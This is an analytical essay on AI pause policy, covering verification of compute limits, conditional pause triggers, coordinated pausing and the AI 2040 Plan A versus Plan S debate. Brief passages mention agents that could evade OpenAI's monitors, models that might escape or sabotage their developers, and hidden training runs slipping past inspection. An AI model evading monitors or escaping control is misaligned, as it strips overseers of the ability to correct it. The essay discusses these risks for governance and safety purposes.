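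None of these laws limits the pace of AI development. A company that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents may train a model of any size. The European power to withdraw a model is the strongest, but it doesn't stop a company from building that model in Texas and using it there for research. Disclosure rules can also lead companies to write documents only to comply. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in practice.

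The laws still make a slowdown somewhat more feasible. They show that a state can impose duties on frontier developers, and each gives officials some practice in reading safety documents. California has particular leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. A state waiting period wouldn't need the president's signature, although companies might challenge it in court or move some work elsewhere.

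Congress could take that option away through federal preemption, in which a national law prevents states from making their own. This nearly happened in 2025, without any national safety rules to replace the state ones. Amodei opposed it then. He now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from negligence lawsuits. For anyone who wants a slowdown, a federal law with weak duties and broad preemption would be worse than no federal law.

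Blocking a dangerous model also requires somebody to decide that it's dangerous. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because they avoid much of this argument, since an official can measure computing power without first settling what a model might do.

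### Would the public support it?

In polls, Americans generally favour caution on AI. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

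The institute campaigns for this kind of prohibition, so its poll deserves some extra suspicion, but Gallup's result is in the same direction. Both polls are more than a year old and predate the incidents of 2026, which probably made people more worried.

The greater difficulty is that people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Neither question mentioned China or the loss of a tool that people use at work. "Rules, even if progress is slower" could also mean anything from SB 53 to a ten-year halt. A politician who wants to know whether voters would punish them for a pause would have to ask about a particular pause, describe its drawbacks, and find out whether people care enough for it to affect their vote. The Republican losses in the midterm elections of November 2026 don't show how voters would react to a pause either, since voters had many other concerns.

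So public opinion probably isn't preventing a slowdown in the United States. Politicians have enough public support to act, but not yet enough public pressure that they have to. That could change quickly after an incident that, unlike the Hugging Face attack, hurt people.

### How could anyone check?

A company can pause voluntarily without anyone verifying it, but it won't hold back for long if it has only its rivals' word that they are doing the same. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies, are meant to solve this problem within one country. Anthropic has offered them desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside the staff of the banks they watch.

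To check whether a company had observed a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know which models the company had trained, when it finished them, and what its researchers had used them for since. Logs could show most of this. Deciding which uses count is harder. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt and which is capabilities work. An AI agent that finds bugs in training code is useful for both. A law could have the evaluator decide instead, or ban all research use for the first few weeks, though a ban would also delay some safety research.

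An agreement between countries would need more than on-site evaluators, because a government could hide a whole project from them. The usual proposal is to monitor computing power, which depends on physical hardware that is hard to make in secret. It would work roughly as follows.

1. **Trace the chips.** A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make most of the special memory these need. Inspectors would start with the production and sales records and follow each batch to its buyer.
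2. **Find the data centres.** A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity companies can hardly miss it. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so nobody will find them this way.
3. **Count.** Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare serial numbers on site with the sales records. Any chips that were sold but not declared are either broken or hidden.
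4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running one doesn't, so the traffic between servers gives a first indication. For more certainty, the developer would keep sealed records of its computations, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched.
5. **Look for what the other steps missed.** This is work for intelligence agencies, and for employees with a safe way to report a secret project.

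The fourth step depends on sampling, which makes it cheaper than it sounds. Suppose a developer divides a year of computing into 10,000 segments and falsifies 300 of them to hide a banned training run. If inspectors rerun just 100 segments chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is about 95%:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even a nearly complete count of chips could miss enough of them for a banned training run. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like the H100 and inspectors could account for 99.99% of them. The missing 1,000, if put in one building, could perform the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft agreement forbids in about 11 days, at the speed MIRI assumes. Verification can therefore limit the size of hidden training runs but never rule them out, and the limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

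Parts of this exist today. Chipmakers keep sales records, satellites photograph data centres, and American officials already try to stop chips from reaching forbidden buyers. thezvi notes that Amodei supports a chip security bill meant to make exported chips verify their location. The bill is intended to enforce export controls, but location verification would also help with the first and third steps of an international agreement. MIRI's 120-day deadline for declaring large clusters seems ambitious, but possible if both governments wanted to meet it.

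The fourth step is further off. Rerunning a computation requires the developer's code and data, which neither Washington nor Beijing will hand to the other's inspectors. The two governments would need sealed equipment that both trusted to report only whether a rule had been broken. Nobody has shown that such equipment works in a large data centre when a government is trying to defeat it. Monitoring built into new chips would not cover years' worth of older chips, so an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors and on devices attached to existing servers. The signatories of the July letter seem to have wanted the government to help develop this kind of tool.

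The computers may also become harder to watch. Inspectors who rely on a company's logs have to trust the software that produces them, and one flaw in OpenAI's systems could have let its agents evade the monitors. If agents did this, a company could break an agreement without any person there deciding to.

### What would make a binding slowdown likely?

In the United States, the closest thing to a binding slowdown is a law with a waiting period. Several of the companies it would restrict want regulation, a waiting period is fairly easy to check, and the public would probably approve. The main obstacle is President Trump. Unless he changes his mind, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and it hasn't come close to passing such a law even by a simple majority. His position isn't completely fixed, since he agreed to an incident channel with China in the same month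 that he refused to add new guardrails. But to support a slowdown, he would have to see it as a way to protect American leadership rather than a threat to it.

Supporters could make this easier by agreeing on a single proposal. At the moment, a sceptical senator can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI want to limit different things. A waiting period would be much harder to dismiss as impractical if every frontier company had already followed it voluntarily for six months and evaluators had confirmed that they did. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a start if the company lets outsiders check it.

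An international slowdown would require the United States and China to accept limits as well as talks. Each would have to trust the inspections before it could rely on the other to keep to the limits. They could start by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one data centre, which would reveal few secrets and show which parts of the process fail. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. This is possible in principle, but an administration that won't accept a 60-day waiting period is very unlikely to agree to it.

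A serious accident could change all these judgements within weeks. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, yet it helped convince Amodei. After a disaster, governments tend to adopt whatever plans are ready, so a tested inspection system and an agreed text would make them more likely to choose a slowdown that works.

Companies will very likely pause for a few weeks again. An American law that slows frontier development by a few months is possible in the next two years, but less likely than not while the president opposes it. A verified agreement with China that lasts for years looks unlikely to be reached in that time. The inspection tools it would need are still worth building well before anyone is ready to sign.

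## Can a pause be written into scaling rules as a condition?

A government or company that won't halt training today might still agree to halt it later if a stated danger appears. This is the idea behind a conditional pause, the most discussed form of overlap between the two camps. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause has in mind some condition for ending it, and could campaign to have that condition written into scaling rules. He thought the same approach was the best way to get a full stop, because people who want one could ask for thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

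His argument needs a condition that somebody can write down. One commenter gave a made-up example of the general form, in which a company would stop scaling if a model scored above 20 on a test for deception and resume once it scored below 10 on a more conservative test. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to build such tests, so it was unfair to blame Anthropic for leaving them out. Hubinger preferred to leave the tests unspecified because any test written in 2023 would be easy to game.

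Another commenter in the thread worried that demanding a condition too early could do harm, because people under pressure to produce numbers measure whatever they can. They had seen this in neuroscience, where researchers change the number of green blocks on a screen, record reaction times and brain activity, and call the result a finding about attention without knowing what attention is. A safety test could have just as little to do with the danger and still become the condition for resuming. Hubinger fairly answered that every success story has to assume somebody solves an unsolved problem, but a regulator still wouldn't know what condition to write in the meantime.

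Joe Collman suggested that where precise conditions aren't possible, a policy can state general ones with very conservative defaults, which the developer may relax only after outsiders have reviewed a compelling argument for doing so. Another suggestion in the thread was to commit to a process, such as having a board of sufficiently cautious outside experts judge whether a training run is good for global safety. A pause can therefore be conditional without a precise test, just as courts can convict people "beyond reasonable doubt" without being able to measure doubt. The commenter who suggested the board also proposed checking whether companies are serious by seeing if any of them will accept a criterion it doesn't already expect to meet, because if none will, scaling policies are just a way to avoid pausing.

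The other main objection is that a rule which assumes scaling will resume isn't really a pause. "We will stop until the protections are ready" assumes the protections will eventually be built, but they may turn out to be impossible to build. Better wording solves part of this problem. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has written that developers shouldn't pursue AI that improves itself fully autonomously "unless and until it can be done safely". The word "unless" allows that this may never be possible. But the wording won't help much if the developer also decides what counts as safe.

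### Why wait for a condition at all?

Unlike an immediate ban on training anything above a fixed size, a conditional pause starts later, when models are more capable. Supporters argue that this lets researchers study more powerful models before the halt, which helps many kinds of alignment work, and gives society practice in dealing with misuse. They also expect the will to stop to grow as evidence of danger accumulates, so a later pause may last longer. And they think a conditional pause is easier to agree on, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

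An immediate pause is easier to explain to the public than a conditional one, simpler to enforce and harder to game. It also can't start too late, unless it is already too late. Supporters of a conditional pause reply that a late start is very unlikely if the trigger is one that models will reach early, such as an AI agent completing ten of the tasks that ARC Evals used to test whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own.

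Under business as usual, companies release a product, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. This works when harms start small, but not when the first serious failure is irreversible. A conditional pause requires testing before such a failure happens.

The events of the past three years support some of these arguments better than others. The will to stop did grow, since companies that ignored the open letter in 2023 paused some of their own training in 2026. Supporters also expected progress to be slower by the time a conditional pause began, which would have weakened the hardware and racing objections, but Amodei now thinks AI systems are speeding up the building of their successors. The argument that agreeing to a conditional pause means giving nothing up holds only while the trigger is far off, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before ever having to keep it.

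Governments would have to prepare for a conditional pause before models reach the trigger. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so if models might reach the trigger in two years, governments that haven't started drafting the agreement would already be late.

### Pausing together

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look too hard for the danger that would make it pause. A proposal known as coordinated pausing tries to remove this penalty. It would work roughly like this:

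1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and notifies the other developers.
3. The others pause the same kind of work, even if their own models haven't failed.
4. Everyone studies the capability and works out what protections it needs.
5. Developers resume once they meet the agreed safety standard.

A developer that reports a failure under this scheme still loses revenue, but it doesn't fall behind its competitors. However, a company that is already behind could be tempted to report a minor failure to stop the leader. Outside evaluators would need to confirm each failure within days, before other developers had to act on it.

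The larger problem is competition law, which is why Amodei wants the government to consider waivers. In the 2023 thread, a commenter who said they weren't a lawyer thought a joint pause was impossible unless the White House created an exemption for AI safety. Another suggested that the companies pause anyway and fight the case in court, since this would at least delay enforcement. That's a lot to ask of a company that has just sold shares to the public, though it might appeal to a small research lab.

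A law that required the pause would avoid most of the legal difficulty, because companies obeying the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Without a law, each company could adopt its own rule to pause when any developer publicly reports a confirmed failure. This is probably safer legally than a signed pact, although it could look like one if executives had discussed it privately first. Notices could go to a government body and list only the capability and the type of work to halt, so that companies don't learn each other's release dates.

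### How early should the trigger be?

The right moment for the trigger depends on the danger. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer can wait until a model has this capability, as long as it can keep the model away from users and thieves while it builds the protections. If the danger is that the model might escape or sabotage its developer, the same trigger comes too late, because the dangerous model already exists. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability.

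A trigger that comes early enough at today's pace may come too late if progress speeds up. Suppose a rule takes effect when models can do research tasks that take a person one week, and the danger begins at 16 weeks. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, there are 16 months between the trigger and the danger. If it doubles every two months, there are eight. Protections that take a year to build would be ready in time only in the first case, so a good rule would move its trigger earlier whenever progress sped up.

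Anthropic's most important threshold works in almost the opposite way. It covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. The reasoning is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. But the other factors could ease, and a cautious rule would take effect before anyone knew whether they would.

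OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of trigger in November 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would depend mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A lower value is better. Its logarithm is easy to calculate:

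log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the values that OpenAI measured on its main dataset. The middle column below converts them into a typical probability for the right token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

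| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

A limit at 0.72 would stop developers just before the next jump that OpenAI expects. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could stop a run before it finished. Perplexity would also be hard for a model to hide, since pretraining rewards predicting text well.

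But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Developers also use different data, which makes their perplexity values hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and close to it, small improvements would correspond to large gains in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity could work as one trigger among several, but it would be a bad one to rely on alone.

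The proposal is much less specific about when developers could resume. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made monitorability the main criterion for passing the first threshold, but it also didn't say who would judge whether developers had met it. Hubinger's complaint that pause advocacy was too vague to act on also applies to this part of OpenAI's proposal.

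### Who has to prove what?

Evidence about a new model is often unclear, so the effect of a rule depends heavily on whether the burden of proof is to show danger or to show safety. Suppose developers propose 100 training runs, and tests show that 10 are dangerous and 30 are safe but leave 60 uncertain. Given the same test results, a rule that halts a run only when there is evidence of danger stops 10 runs, while a rule that requires evidence of safety stops 70.

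Some critics feared in 2023 that scaling policies would put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Governments might copy the policies and let companies scale until an auditor could prove danger, whereas regulators in other high-risk industries expect companies to show safety first. One reply was that developers might be unable to get evidence of safety without building the models that such a requirement forbids. Small steps reduce this difficulty, because a developer can use what it learns from one permitted model to argue for a slightly more capable one.

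Other industries put the burden on the developer to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An aircraft maker, for example, has to support each step of its argument with evidence, and a regulator can reject the argument. Using a safety case to decide whether to train an AI model is harder, because the developer has to make the argument before the finished model exists.

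OpenAI moved in this direction on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

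A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run.

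Letting each reviewer veto a run catches more bad safety cases than a majority vote does, but it also stops more good runs. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a bad safety case. At least one of them will spot it 97% of the time, but a majority will do so only 78% of the time. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good cases, individual vetoes would stop 27% of good runs, while a majority vote would stop about 3%. Three executives at the same company aren't independent, though, because they have the same deadlines and may all have missed the same flaw.

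OpenAI had already reversed the burden of proof for some alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. This was a conditional pause in practice, though OpenAI again judged for itself whether the condition was met.

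The September statement shifts much of the burden of proof within OpenAI to the training teams. A team that can't make its case isn't supposed to continue, whereas before it would have had to stop only after a test found danger. However, the requirement covers reinforcement learning and not the pretraining before it, and it doesn't specify how low the risk must be. Nobody outside the company can reject a case. The report in the Chinese press mentions access for auditors and for the internal Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its safety advisory group and that the committee oversees them.

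Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. If governments adopted that recommendation, the burden of proof would fall on developers, roughly as many pause advocates want.

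### Promises made alone and promises made together

A company may be willing to do much more if its rivals do the same. Collman therefore suggested that each developer publish separate commitments for acting alone, under an agreement with other developers, and under an international agreement. Outsiders could then see how much of a company's reluctance to do more came from competition and how much from its own views about the risk. Collman thought that a company whose commitments were identical in all three cases had made a mistake.

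Version 3 of Anthropic's policy does use a split of this kind. The table compares Collman's three levels with the current text.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Acting alone | Its own planned protections, and delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that the risk is contained |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
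| National or international rules | Nothing specific; it recommends outside judges and consistent rules between countries |

Collman wanted companies to add stronger commitments that would apply if there were an agreement, whereas Anthropic mostly weakened what it had promised to do without one. GovAI notes that some of the measures Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry used to be unilateral commitments.

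Another flaw in the promise to match competitors is that it depends on strong evidence that they are already careful, so somebody else has to go first. If three careless companies all made this promise, none of them would have to change. A better promise would take effect on a fixed date once all three had signed it, as many treaties enter into force after enough countries have ratified them.

An agreement would also make some protections easier to achieve. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the regime included China, for example, the remaining attackers would be much weaker, and companies might meet the resumption condition sooner.

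Deciding what should happen if rivals refuse to join is harder. Without an exception, the rule could leave the least careful developer in front, but if the exception is easy to use, the rule won't stop anybody in a race. Anthropic makes its exception somewhat hard to use. If it decides to proceed largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve, and it has to report how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. This adds scrutiny, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. thezvi sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy and thinks this makes its exact wording less important than it would normally be.

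### One clause in two versions

The choice of trigger, judge and exceptions can turn the same basic promise into two very different rules. Here is a weak version of a clause about AI that could automate AI research:

> If our tests show that a model can do most of our research without human help, we will put appropriate safeguards in place before we train a more capable one. Our chief executive will decide which safeguards are appropriate. We may change this commitment if competitors do not make similar ones.

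And here is a strong version:

> We will not train a model more capable than Model M unless independent reviewers, whom we neither choose nor pay, have accepted our written case for its safety. The case must show either that the new model could not do most of our research without human help, or that we could keep it under control if it did. If the reviewers are unsure, we will not train it. Our competitors' conduct does not change this. Any amendment takes effect twelve months after we publish it.

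| Situation | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The planned model clearly couldn't do the research | No halt | No halt once reviewers agree |
| The evidence is unclear | No halt | Halt |
| It could do the research, and good protections are ready | No halt | No halt once reviewers agree |
| It could do the research, protections are poor, and no rival is close | Halt until the chief executive is satisfied | Halt until the reviewers are satisfied |
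| The same, but a careless rival is close | Probably no halt | Halt for at least twelve months |
| Nobody knows how to control such a model | Depends on what the chief executive calls appropriate | Halt with no end date |

The weak version reliably halts training only when the danger is obvious and the company would lose little by stopping. Even then, it takes effect only after the company has built a model with the dangerous capability. The strong version halts training in four of the six situations, and the company can't avoid the halt by rewriting the rule during a crisis. The company can still end the halt by giving notice and waiting a year, so only a law could make it last longer against the company's wishes.

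Much of the remaining disagreement would be about Model M. If M is the best model that exists today, the clause is an immediate pause with a condition for resuming. If M is two generations away, it's a conditional pause that companies might accept more readily. People who disagree about how dangerous current models are could therefore agree on everything except which model to name. They would still have to agree on the reviewers, and someone who thinks training should resume only with broad public consent wouldn't leave the decision to a panel of experts.

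A company that fears careless rivals is unlikely to sign the strong version alone. It could add a condition that the clause takes effect only once named competitors have signed it too, or once a law requires it. The clause would protect nobody until then, but signing it would put almost no burden on the company. A company that refused even that could no longer blame its refusal on the fear of pausing alone.

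## Is it safer to keep scaling slowly under an international deal or to stop first?

People who agree that the United States and China should limit AI together also disagree about the choice of Model M. Some would stop at the models that exist when the two governments sign a deal. Others would continue slowly until AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and stop there. The most detailed case for continuing is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

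The main alternative to Plan A is Plan S, which is to halt first and scale later, if at all. Lifland, who helped write AI 2040, prefers Plan A because he doubts any deal would last long. Most of the critics who prefer Plan S doubt that regulators could carry out Plan A safely.

### Who has to be willing to act?

The plan letters predate the AI 2040 scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, used A to D in an October 2025 LessWrong post to sort plans by how much political will they need. Safety researchers can't choose how much political will there is, so they need a plan for each level. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives one-line versions of the plans as they appear in AI 2040, with Plan S added.

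| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | Agree to a verified slowdown |
| B | The American government, without China | Try to sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading company | Uses up its lead on safety work |
| D | Nobody who could slow the race | Race to superintelligence |
| S | The American and Chinese governments | Shut down the development of more capable AI |

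Plan C still requires a lot from one company. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the plan assumes a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead commits it to something like Plan C. In July thezvi thought the world was still mostly on Plan D, and the company pauses later in the year moved it only slightly towards Plan C.

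### How Plan A would work

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, lists four principles:

- Buy time, by banning the very fast progress that could come from automating AI research.
- Make research at the largest training centres public, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private.
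- Let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gets far ahead.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the computing power that countries have added under it gets destroyed.

Much of the plan depends on the last principle, though it may sound strange. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the data centres would be located where a rival could easily attack them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to address the problem of stockpiled hardware, which arises because Plan A lets computing power grow.

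It also explains why the scenario's regulators try to get most improvements from larger training runs and as few as possible from better algorithms. Inspectors can count computers, and a rival can destroy them, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. This approach is almost the opposite of MIRI's draft treaty, which limits training runs to a fixed size.

Plan A would reach superintelligence about ten years after the deal begins, in roughly these stages:

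| Stage | Approximate length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Opening pause | 1 year | The monitoring system is ready |
| Slow scaling to the level of top experts | 4 years | High confidence that each step is safe |
| Pause at that level | 5 years, or longer | Very high confidence in alignment |
| Superintelligence | From 2040 in the scenario | |

During the slow scaling, developers would have to make safety cases, and in one of the scenario's less happy branches, regulators approve a flawed one. The pause that begins when AI reaches the level of top experts has no fixed end. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the same interview, Kokotajlo says that governments could extend it indefinitely. Plan A therefore also includes a long conditional pause, but at a point when AI is far more capable than it is today.

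The authors hope to get a great deal of safety research done before and during that pause. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of them describes a very long period in which many people have access to AI of about human level for years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of useful safety effort and the "safety tax" developers can accept, meaning the extra burden of doing things safely, both matter more than the length of the slowdown. Three years of alignment work by thousands of people with good AI assistance would be worth more than ten years in which hardly anyone worked on it.

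Plan S has several versions. The version Lifland finds most attractive halts capabilities progress for at least three to five years, then scales to the level of top experts and on to superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A. Other people want a delay of more than 25 years. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, which puts it among the longer versions.

### How long would a deal last?

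Lifland puts the risk of deal decline, in which the agreement dissolves or loses much of its effect, at roughly 35–40% within five years. He thinks each outcome accounts for about half of that risk. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and says that this is his own view and his co-authors might disagree on the details.

His argument is clearest for a deal that dissolves after three years. Under Plan A, people would have spent part of that time using better AI for alignment research and to improve how governments make decisions. Under Plan S, they would also have gained three years, which is still better than no deal, but their AI would be no better than at the start and would have done much less useful work. If a deal might end at any time, Lifland thinks it makes sense to get as much out of each year as possible, provided the scaling is safe.

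He gives the risk for five years only. To extend it, one can assume that the yearly risk never changes. If p is the chance of decline within five years, then:

chance that the deal is still intact after t years = (1 − p)^(t/5)

This gives a risk of about 9% a year. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for dissolution alone, at half of Lifland's figure.

| Years since the deal began | Still intact | Has not dissolved |
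|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74–77% | 87–89% |
| 5 | 60–65% | 80–83% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 64–68% |
| 30 | 5–8% | 26–32% |

These numbers make a thirty-year halt look nearly hopeless, at least if it needs a fully intact deal. They are also bad for Plan A, which takes ten years. If Lifland is right and the rate is constant, the deal will more likely than not have declined before anyone builds superintelligence under it.

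The yearly risk probably wouldn't be constant. It might be highest in the first few years, when the inspection system is new and a change of president could end the deal. If the risk halved after year five, the deal's chance of lasting ten years would rise to about 50%, and its chance of lasting thirty years to about 20%. Or the risk might increase over time, because better algorithms make cheating easier and a government that believes it is close to superintelligence has more to gain by leaving.

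Lifland guesses that decline is more likely under Plan S, because better AI would help people develop technologies that stabilise a deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the scenario's main example of such a technology, reliable lie detection. Once officials can prove that they aren't cheating, anyone who refuses needs an excuse. The review also points out that such tools would be weak at the start, when the deal would need them most. Lifland isn't confident about the overall effect, since rapid AI progress could also destabilise an agreement.

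It matters a lot here whether a deal is impaired or dissolved. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, entered into force in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but continued to observe the treaty's warhead limits. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) notes that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It was impaired for its last three years but still had some effect. One treaty isn't enough to estimate how often AI deals would fail, but it suggests that counting every impaired deal as a lost one is too pessimistic.

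An impaired AI deal might be more dangerous than an impaired nuclear one. If inspectors lost access to a few data centres, a government could use them to train a model that gave it a decisive advantage, whereas a few dozen extra warheads wouldn't have done that for Russia. But impairment might only mean that inspectors took three months longer to get into a building. Separate estimates for mild and severe impairment would be useful.

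### Is a simple rule safer?

One critic who replied to Lifland thinks Plan S would be much easier to achieve because it has a simple rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to make many fine judgements about what counts as safe while the whole industry expects to continue, and telling good safety cases from bad ones is basically an unsolved problem. The critic would feel better about Plan A if the American government became much less corrupt after the 2028 election. They also want the world to have several years, instead of Plan A's one, to get used to treating every new training run as dangerous.

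Another reader imagined how these judgements might work in practice. India's leading company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model also seems subtly smarter, although the standard benchmarks don't show it. They email the American regulator, who is also getting emails about a biased European model, a Brazilian one that is too persuasive, and a computing cluster in the ocean that is harming fish, while defending American companies against complaints from China and India. It's hard to believe that the regulator would pick out the email about the Indian model.

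The authors don't claim to have solved this. In a reply under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of them accepts that the nations of the world would have to "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis", but argues that public research and mutually assured compute destruction would still be a significant improvement on no deal. That is probably true, but it is a comparison with Plan D, which Plan S would also improve on.

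Lifland largely agrees with the critics that Plan S is simpler. He thinks its opening phase is harder to mess up, and that Plan A carries a greater risk that someone will misjudge the danger, scale too fast and cause a catastrophe. But anyone who wants to resume scaling eventually will need the same kind of regulator as Plan A. Unless the halt is permanent, Plan S only postpones the difficult judgements, though the regulator can use the extra time to prepare for them.

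A simple rule may also be easier to keep. One critic argued that scaling closer to dangerous capabilities could weaken a deal by going past a natural line. Any larger training run breaks a rule against training anything bigger, but if training may continue as long as it's safe, a government can always claim that its latest model was safe enough, and the others have to argue about evidence. The line would be harder to defend if it no longer matched the danger, for example because better algorithms made small training runs dangerous.

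### How much would better AI help?

Lifland's argument also fails if better AI doesn't produce much useful safety research. One critic wrote that, in their experience, alignment research isn't limited by a lack of the skills that current AI has or is on track to gain, and the exceptional work that brings a solution much closer certainly isn't. They also weren't sure that even the best available safeguards would contain AI at the level of top experts, and they didn't expect dozens of companies to use those safeguards every time for years.

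The point about current AI is weaker than it looks, because Plan A would use AI that matches the best human researchers. Such a system could presumably do exceptional research, but it might not try to get the right answer, and people might be unable to tell. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts that people would listen to it.

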